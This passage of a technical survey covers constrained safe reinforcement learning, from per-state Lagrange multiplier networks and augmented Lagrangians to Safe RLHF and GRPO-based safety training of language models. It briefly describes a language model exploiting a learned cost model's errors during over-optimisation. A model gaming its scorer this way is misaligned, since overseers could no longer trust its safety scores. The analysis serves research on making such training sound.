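In some states, such as when the car is skidding toward a wall, no policy can meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely. Ma and colleagues therefore use the multiplier to judge whether a state can be made safe. Zero means that the state is below its limit, a moderate value means that it is at the limit, and a value above 2 (a threshold they chose for their tasks) suggests that no policy could make it safe. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) interprets the multiplier in the same way for a driving agent. The reachability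 method from Ganai and colleagues needs a separate estimate to judge whether a state can be made safe.

FAC exceeded the limit in only 8 of 100 episodes on the car task and 3 of 100 on the button task. But its average rate of unsafe steps was about 6 percent on both, well below the limit, and its return on the car task was about a third lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. Some of the improvement therefore comes from its lower average rate of unsafe steps. PPO-Lagrangian with a 6 percent limit would have been a fairer baseline.

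Ma and colleagues also prove, under convexity assumptions, that the state-wise constraint allows at least as much reward as the average one, which is strange because the state-wise constraint is stricter. They prove separately that if every starting state can be made safe, any policy that meets the state-wise limits also meets the average limit. In that case, both constraints would have to allow the same reward.

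### How a network spreads and loses penalties

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC still oscillates. To reduce the oscillation, they update the multiplier network less often and don't begin training it until predicted costs approach the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the network worsens the multiplier's usual lag, because changing its weights for one state also changes its output for other states.

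Write $F(x)$ for the expected future cost from state $x$ minus the limit. True gradient ascent on the multiplier function would change each state's multiplier by $\alpha F(x)$. For a small step, gradient ascent on the weights instead changes it by about

$$\Delta\lambda(x)\approx\alpha\sum_y F(y)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(y),$$

where the sum covers the states in the batch. The two agree only if each state's gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other state's. Nearby states usually have similar gradients, which is what lets a network generalise.

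For example, a hazard might have $F=1$ and a safe spot beside it $F=-0.1$. Both multipliers start at zero, both gradients have length 1, and the inner product of the gradients is 0.8. With $\alpha=0.1$, the hazard's multiplier should rise to 0.1 and the safe spot's should stay at zero. The weight update instead raises them to 0.092 and 0.07, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the safe spot.

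The opposite error occurs when the agent stops visiting the hazard. If new batches contain only the safe spot, each update lowers the safe spot's multiplier by 0.01 and also lowers the hazard's by 0.008. After 12 updates, the hazard is as dangerous as before but has no penalty, and the agent can return to it. A large replay buffer delays this loss but may not prevent it. In the ALaM experiments described below, training lasted 4 million steps and the buffer held 2 million, so the first half of the data was gone by the end.

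### ALaM step by step

The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, or ALaM, changes both the policy's objective and the way the multiplier network learns. It first turns each inequality $F(x)\le0$ into an equation by adding a slack variable $p(x)\ge0$, the amount of unused safety in that state, so that $F(x)+p(x)=0$. The objective to minimise is then

$$-J_r(\pi)+\int\lambda(x)\big(F(x)+p(x)\big)\,dx+\frac{\rho}{2}\int\big(F(x)+p(x)\big)^2dx.$$

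For a fixed policy, this is a quadratic in $p(x)$, and its minimum has a closed form:

$$p(x)=\max\Big(-\frac{\lambda(x)}{\rho}-F(x),\;0\Big)$$

Substituting this back removes the slack variable, so the algorithm never has to learn it. The effective penalty weight in each state is then $\max(\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),0)$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\rho=5$, the weight is 1 in a state that exceeds its limit by 0.1, 0.5 in a state exactly at the limit, and 0 in a state at least 0.1 below it. The $\rho F(x)$ term is the proportional term of PID control, applied separately in each state.

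The effective weight also supplies the network's training target. At the minimum, the policy balances reward against cost as though the multiplier were already $\max(\lambda+\rho F,0)$, so ALaM trains the network toward that value by regression:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\big(\lambda_w(x)-\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)\big)^2\big],\qquad \lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\big)$$

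In the example with the hazard and $\rho=0.1$, the targets are 0.1 for the hazard and 0 for the safe spot. With a regression step size of 0.5, one step gives 0.05 and 0.04, which is nearly as bad as gradient ascent. After five steps the values are 0.07 and 0.03, and after twenty they are 0.094 and 0.006. Regression removes the spillover only if it runs long enough against a fixed target.

The gap between target and output is $\rho F$ wherever the target is above zero, so the first regression step points in the same direction as gradient ascent. ALaM takes five steps per update at a learning rate of 0.00001, which probably closes only a small part of the gap. The published loss also defines the target using the current weights. If the code recomputes the target after each step, the procedure is gradient ascent except where the target is zero.

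That exception may matter a lot, because once a safe state's multiplier reaches zero, its target is also zero and the state no longer contributes to weight updates. In the example, this happens after seven updates, when the hazard still has 0.036 of its penalty. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a library with its own version of FAC, passes the network's output through a softplus function, which flattens out near zero and should have a similar effect.

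Finally, ALaM raises $\rho$ by 1 percent, up to a maximum of 5, when the root mean square of $F+p$ over a batch exceeds $1/\rho$. It updates the multiplier network only once per 200 policy updates, so that the policy has time to adapt.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The paper proves that ALaM's multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that every limit point of the policies is globally optimal. The proof assumes that:

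- the reward is concave in the policy, and the future cost from every state is convex in it;
- both change continuously with the policy and stay bounded;
- each round finds the exact best policy for the current multipliers;
- the network reproduces its target exactly.

The last assumption rules out the two problems that the network introduces, spillover to neighbours and lost penalties. The theorem therefore supports the quadratic penalty but is little evidence on whether regression fixes those problems. Convergence is also weak in the mathematical sense, meaning that the average multiplier over any fixed region converges but the multiplier at a single state might not.

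The correct multipliers must also be finite, which requires a policy with a safety margin. If $F$ is the future cost itself and the limit is zero, no policy has such a margin. The experiments relax the limit to 0.1. With $\gamma=0.99$, this allows a state to have one certain violation about 230 steps ahead, but states closer to the violation would exceed their own limits.

### Evidence that the multipliers train more steadily

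The experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, and most of the compared methods were built on SAC. FAC and SAC with a single multiplier both oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, both averaged over the last tenth of training.

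The paper reports these results as learning curves and normalised scores, without a table of returns and costs, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The normalisation scales each task by the best and worst results in the comparison, so adding or removing a weak baseline would change the scores.

An ablation kept the quadratic penalty but replaced regression with gradient ascent. Training oscillated more, and both return and safety were worse. This is the most direct evidence for the new update, though it doesn't separate the effect of repeated regression steps from that of the zero floor. There is no test of regression without the quadratic penalty.

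Maps of the learned multipliers give some evidence about spillover. As a robot's speed increased, ALaM's multipliers rose around obstacles, where it would need more room to brake, and fell inside them, where it would leave sooner. FAC's network assigned a high penalty to almost the whole arena at high speed. The maps come from trained networks, so they can't show whether either network lost needed penalties during training.

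All of these tests use the simulator's true cost. A learned cost would probably be harder to use with state-wise multipliers, because errors in different states no longer cancel. If a model overstates future cost by 5 in half of the states and understates it by 5 in the rest, the average used to update a single multiplier is still correct. A multiplier network, however, raises the penalty in the first half and lowers it in the second.

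### The same penalty with one multiplier

Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD), from *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, uses the quadratic penalty without a multiplier network. Its policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. This lets it represent several distinct good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, whereas the usual bell-shaped distribution centres on one.

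The refinement steps aim for actions with probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}_A(s,a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a temperature and

$$\mathcal{L}_A(s,a)=-Q(s,a)+\frac{\big(\lambda+\rho(Q_c(s,a)-d)\big)_+^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho}.$$

In ALGD, $\lambda$ is a single number, but the cost critic makes the effective penalty weight $(\lambda+\rho(Q_c(s,a)-d))_+$ vary with the state. This avoids the network's spillover, but critic errors affect the penalty weight directly. Near the limit, the quadratic term adds curvature $\rho\nabla_aQ_c\nabla_aQ_c^\top$. Stooke and colleagues obtained the same kind of matrix from proportional control, but here it acts on actions instead of policy weights. The added curvature smooths the objective only in the direction in which cost changes, so the objective may not become convex.

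According to the paper's theorem, adding the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the correct multiplier. This looks wrong when the limit applies to an average. In the two-action example with a temperature of 0.01, the correct multiplier is about 1.008. Adding the penalty with $\rho=1$ divides the odds of the risky action by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Lowering the multiplier to about 0.81 restores the right probability, but with many actions, a single multiplier can't restore all the probabilities.

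In experiments, ALGD's multiplier and rewards were much steadier than those of a diffusion policy with the ordinary Lagrangian. Adding the quadratic penalty to SAC's usual policy did not consistently help. Stability also depends on the value of $\rho$. On one button task, training was steadiest with values from 0.5 to 2, while smaller values gave high variance and very large ones concentrated the policy on so few actions that exploration suffered.

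ALGD is slower to train because it estimates each refinement direction from several sampled actions. Its reported training time was 28.6 seconds on Safety Gym, compared with 10 to 11 for SAC-based methods, and 67.4 seconds on the speed-limit tasks, compared with 24 to 26. Evaluation on Safety Gym took 4.9 seconds for ALGD and less than 3 for the SAC-based methods, though the paper calls evaluation times comparable. The paper gives no convergence guarantee for training the policy, critics and multiplier together.

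### Replacing the multiplier with a budget

An older alternative avoids the search for a saddle point. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, minimise a task cost $J$ subject to a safety condition $h\le0$ by introducing a budget $z$ for the task cost:

$$\min_z\;z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_\pi\max\big(h(\pi),\;J(\pi)-z\big)\le0$$

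The inner problem finds the best policy for a given budget, and the outer problem finds the smallest budget for which that policy is safe. In the two-action example, let the task cost be the lost reward, $1-p$, and let $h=p-0.3$. The inner solution is $p=(1.3-z)/2$, where the two terms are equal, with value $(0.7-z)/2$. A budget of 0.5 gives $p=0.4$, which is unsafe, and a budget of 0.9 gives $p=0.2$, which is needlessly cautious. Repeatedly halving the search interval leads to $z=0.7$ and $p=0.3$. The policy changes gradually with $z$, but jumps between extremes as the multiplier passes 1.

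For a robot, $h$ is the worst safety value over the trajectory. So and Fan train one policy on a range of random budgets. The policy takes the budget $z$ as an extra input, and $z$ falls by the task cost at each step. After training, they search for the best $z$ in each state and fit a network to the results. The budget differs between states, as FAC's multiplier does, but training does not adjust it in response to the policy.

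They also attribute the steadier training to the fact that the budget only determines which term is larger and doesn't scale either gradient. A multiplier for a zero-violation constraint, by contrast, can only rise, and the safety gradient grows in proportion to it. Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ restrains that growth but shrinks the task gradient to 1 percent of its size at $\lambda=99$.

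So and Fan tested the method on a simulated F16 fighter jet that had to settle at a low altitude inside a narrow corridor.

| Method | Safe runs | Runs that settled at the target |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed penalty of 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, fixed penalty of 10 | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| PID control of the multiplier | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Budget fixed at 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Best budget for each state | 82.3% | 84.3% |

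The improvement over PID control is very large, but the test was especially hard for a multiplier. The cost limit was zero, and staying safe may have been impossible from some random starting states, so the multiplier kept rising. So and Fan found that changing any of the three PID gains mainly changed how fast it rose. The published results also don't include the spread across seeds.

Later work has extended the method. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) compares it with a fixed collision penalty and finds that the penalty produced badly scaled value predictions and unstable actions, because the value function jumps at the boundary of the unsafe region. *EpiFlow* (2026) adapts the budget to learning from recorded data, which So and Fan left for future work.

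The search for the budget $z$ depends on a learned safety prediction, so underestimating danger makes too small a budget look safe. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a driving controller by looking for the budget at which the predicted safety value is slightly below zero. The paper reports steadier training than with common Lagrangian methods. If the safety function $h$ were trained alongside the policy, the policy, its value function and the best budget for each state would have to adapt each time $h$ was retrained.

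## Learned safety costs in language model training

Nobody can write a formula for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so a safety cost for language models has to come from human judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, already gets its reward this way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well under the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added a second learned model for harm and a Lagrange multiplier to balance reward against harm.

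### Fitting the cost model

Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of harm and helpfulness, because the two often conflict. For example, a refusal to explain a crime is harmless but unhelpful. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. They agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

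The cost model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $C(x,y)$. Let $s=+1$ for an answer marked harmful and $s=-1$ for one marked harmless. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. An answer with a cost of 2, for example, adds 0.13 to the loss if the crowdworker marked it harmful and 2.13 if not.

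The safety labels determine where zero falls on the cost scale, which comparisons alone can't do. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, the same ambiguity that OSIL has, but it would put every harmless answer on the wrong side of zero.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues found this impractical to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the later ones. A limit on the average doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers. For example, the average is −3 if 90 percent of answers have a cost of −4 and the other 10 percent, which are harmful, have a cost of 6.

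### The multiplier and the three rounds

The policy update is PPO with the objective divided by $1+\lambda$, as in the work of Stooke and colleagues. The multiplier moves on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C-d)$$

Here $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. The update keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier very slow to recover. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a constant excess of 2, $\lambda$ takes about 225 updates to climb from 0.05 to 0.5, compared with six under the ordinary update. A multiplier of 5, however, falls by a third in one update if the cost is 2 below the limit. After a long period of safe outputs, the penalty could therefore be nearly absent when the model starts producing unsafe ones.

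Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08 percent of their evaluation prompts. In each round, the current model answered a set of prompts and crowdworkers judged the answers. The researchers trained new reward and cost models on those judgements, then kept both fixed while training the language model. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to make the latest model fail, a practice called red teaming.

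After three rounds, 2.45 percent of answers were harmful, and helpfulness had also improved. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons, respectively.

The cost model stayed fixed within each round and was updated between rounds. This worked, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the process would converge, and the prompts and several training settings changed along with the cost model. The cost model separated safe from unsafe answers with 95.6 percent accuracy in the first round, 84.5 percent in the second and 85.9 percent in the third. The red-team prompts probably made the task harder, and a safer model's mistakes may also be subtler.

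Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. The evidence for adapting the weight is modest because the paper reports no spread across seeds and no results for weights between 2 and 5.

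### How text differs from robotics

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the text so far. The cost model scores only the finished answer, so every token before the last has a cost of zero. As with RLSF's whole-episode labels, the score doesn't identify which steps caused the cost, and here the cost critic has to estimate that. Text is otherwise much simpler than a robot arena because choosing a token just appends it, so one can treat the whole answer as a single action from an enormous list.

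RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the current model $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost. After the division by $1+\lambda$, the two halves always add up to a weight of $\beta/2$, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't weaken the penalty.

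Like entropy regularisation, this penalty makes the best policy for a given multiplier unique:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In the two-action example with a starting probability of 0.3 for the risky action and $\beta=0.05$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1.01 now lowers the best $p$ from 0.34 to 0.26 instead of from 1 to 0.

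That damping is often too weak to stop the multiplier's oscillation. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, ran this example with step sizes of 0.6. The plain primal-dual method failed to converge, but their optimistic version converged. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous plain updates spiral outward by about 2 percent per step at these settings but would converge with a multiplier step below about 0.24, so optimism seems mainly to allow larger steps.

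Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of their method converges, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. With a neural network, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the smallest probability the model gives to any possible answer. A 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of one half has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the guarantee may be very loose for real text.

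They also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic run ended within the limit with a competitive reward, and the plain run ended less safe. But they deliberately chose unstable settings. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned plain method. They also made only the multiplier's update optimistic, an approach that Moskovitz and colleagues had proved can fail in general.

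### When the answers leave the cost model's data

The longer a language model trains against a fixed learned score, the less its answers resemble the ones that people judged. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result for rewards: the learned score keeps rising, while true quality rises for a while and then often falls. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the KL penalty alone has not prevented this. With a cost model, once the language model learned to exploit its mistakes, the learned cost would drop below the limit and the multiplier would fall, weakening the penalty on unsafe answers.

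Moskovitz and colleagues, who also developed ReLOAD, proposed a constraint to remedy over-optimisation in a separate 2023 paper. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of the method that first trains agents without the KL penalty to find the learned score at which a more trusted scorer stops improving. A constrained run then aims for that score while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when there are several reward models, each gets its own threshold and multiplier. The method needs the trusted scorer to find the thresholds, and a threshold found on one set of runs may be wrong for a run that reaches the same score with different answers.

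More labels on the starting model's answers may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to early answers generally isn't the best fit to later ones, however much data there is. Suppose the true cost of an answer is $u^2$, where $u$ measures how much dangerous detail it contains, and the cost model is a straight line in $u$. For answers spread evenly between $u=0$ and $u=1$, the best line is $u-\tfrac16$, which is off by at most 0.17. At $u=2$, it predicts 1.83 when the true cost is 4.

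*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compares a frozen reward model with one that keeps adapting to the current policy's answers during PPO. With the adapting reward model, the true reward rose faster and the policy generalised better to a separate test set. This supports updating a learned score during training, but the experiment had no cost limit, so it doesn't show how a multiplier is affected by those updates.

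### A scorer that ranks well but misleads the multiplier

Many recent projects replace PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The cost model only has to rank the answers correctly for this step. Updating the multiplier also requires an accurate average cost, because the update compares that average with the limit.

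In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10 percent each on harmful assistance and on refusals of harmless requests. The costs were probabilities from a frozen, general-purpose language model. If this scorer's average is too high by $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, the multiplier can settle only where the true rate is $\varepsilon-b$, just as with a biased cost critic.

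The scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal limit would have required an impossible true rate of −6 percent. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model refused very few harmless requests. The resulting pressure against refusing also undermined the limit on harm.

Han used about 200 labelled answers per question to correct the scores, converting them into realistic rates for the penalty and the multiplier with a step-shaped function that preserves their order. Han used the raw scores for the base reward because the steps would have given many different answers the same score. The table shows averages over three seeds, with each objective standardised separately.

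| Method | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Final multipliers (harm, refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | none |
| Limits with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10, 2.42 |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92, 0.00 |

Correction reduced harm in every seed. It also tripled needless refusals compared with standard GRPO, but that test had only 100 harmless requests. On a larger set of 400, the needless refusal rate was at most 2 percent. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests gave a similar harm rate of 5.0 percent, but the model then refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests.

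Small differences in refusal rates are hard to interpret because the rates vary so much between runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains a language model on its own selected outputs, without a multiplier, and compares two seeds. The rate of needless refusals on one test differed between seeds by up to 8.0 percentage points, while the rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points.

To isolate the effect of the average, Han distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 made them all larger, and both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three seeds. Cubing the probabilities made them smaller, and both multipliers ended at zero. Harm in the cubed condition was 12.2 percent, no lower than without a limit. A multiplier that settles smoothly can therefore mean that the constraint no longer affects training.

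The correction depends on the policy. The error in the refusal scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout a run, but the error in the harm scores changed as the policy changed. Han therefore fitted the correction to answers from throughout an earlier training run, not just its start. In one constrained run with that correction, the estimated rates stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates from step 20 on. The runs lasted only 80 steps, so it isn't clear how long a fixed correction stays accurate.

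Even with a scorer whose average was nearly right, the benefit varied a lot. Across three seeds, the limits reduced harmful answers by 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 percentage points. The seed with the smallest reduction had the lowest early estimate of harm, so its multiplier rose least.

A test with the same scorer also adds to Safe RLHF's comparison of fixed weights. Fixing the harm penalty at 2, the adaptive multiplier's peak, gave 8.1 percent harm, close to the adaptive run's 7.6 percent. Fixing it at 1.42, the adaptive run's final value, gave 12.0 percent, about the same as no limit. A fixed weight can evidently work as well as an adaptive one, but finding a good one here required an adaptive run, and that run's final multiplier was too low to use as the fixed weight.

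### When normalisation cancels the penalty

Standard GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. If the reward for answering a harmful prompt is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm, and the penalty is $\lambda p$, the total is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. The differences between totals and their standard deviation are both proportional to $1+\lambda$, so the factor cancels and the policy update is the same at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=10$. In Han's three runs with this version, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm was 10.2 percent, compared with 8.9 percent without limits.

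Girgis and colleagues analyse the more general case. If one adds up the reward and several weighted costs before dividing, the effective weight on cost $k$ is

$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that cost in the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined score. Changing one multiplier changes $\sigma_S$ and with it every other weight. Their Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and each cost separately and applies the multipliers afterwards.

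In a grid world with lava and a limited battery, this version varied less across five seeds. Its violations rose toward the 1 percent limits, while those of the combined version fell almost to zero early on, leaving the permitted cost unused. Language models were also trained on school maths problems, with a reward for short solutions and constraints on correctness and formatting. The table shows the share of correct answers.

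| Model size (parameters) | PPO-Lagrangian | Combined before dividing | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

All these costs come from fixed rules, so the results are about the multiplier and provide little evidence about learned costs. Separate standardisation could cause trouble with a learned cost once most answers are safe, because the penalty may act at full strength on differences that are only noise in the scorer. For example, harm scores of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 become the same values after standardisation as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Not dividing by the standard deviation avoids this. In Han's experiments, the version without the division, using corrected scores, ended with 6.1 percent harm instead of 4.8 percent, but its KL divergence from the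 starting model was only about half as large.

### Finding the multiplier before training

If the reward and cost models are frozen, one can compute the multiplier before training the language model at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ to write the dual function in terms of the starting model alone. For a cost limit $d$, it is

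$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

The method samples 128 answers from the starting model for each of 1,000 prompts, scores them, and finds the $\lambda\ge0$ that minimises $D$, which is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint. The language model then trains once with that penalty. The multiplier stays fixed during training, so it can't oscillate. In the two-action example with a starting probability of 0.3, the method gives the correct multiplier of 1 immediately.

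In tests on Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF models, the safety gains predicted from the samples were close to those of the trained models. But the estimate can be fragile. At $\beta=0.1$, a value used in some experiments, an answer whose combined score is one unit higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much in the inner average, so a handful of the 128 samples may determine the result.

Huang and colleagues require the trained model to be safer than the starting model by a chosen margin. A constant error in the cost model cancels because it affects both models' scores equally. This would mostly remove the steady bias in Han's refusal scores, but not the changing bias in the harm scores. A theorem bounds the shortfall in safety by a constant times the cost model's error on the starting model's answers. That constant presumably grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting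 model rarely gave.

Other methods avoid parts of the loop. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) solves a similar one-dimensional problem for the multiplier and applies the result when the model generates answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reweights existing comparisons and trains on them, which takes about 300 times less computation than online training but performs worse.

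*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps online training but replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. In the two-action example, any weight above 1 would keep $p$ near 0.3, with small jumps around the limit. The designer must still choose a weight larger than the correct multiplier, which depends on the scale of the learned cost. A biased cost model would also trigger the penalty at the wrong times.

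As with robots, none of this makes the model safe during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

Recent theoretical work addresses both problems by collecting human feedback on the current policy. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves global convergence for a primal-dual method that has no fitted reward model to go out of date. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further with a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy used in training within the harmlessness limits, including the slightly altered policies it runs to estimate gradients. This approach needs a continual supply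 of human comparisons during training, which learned reward and cost models were meant to avoid.
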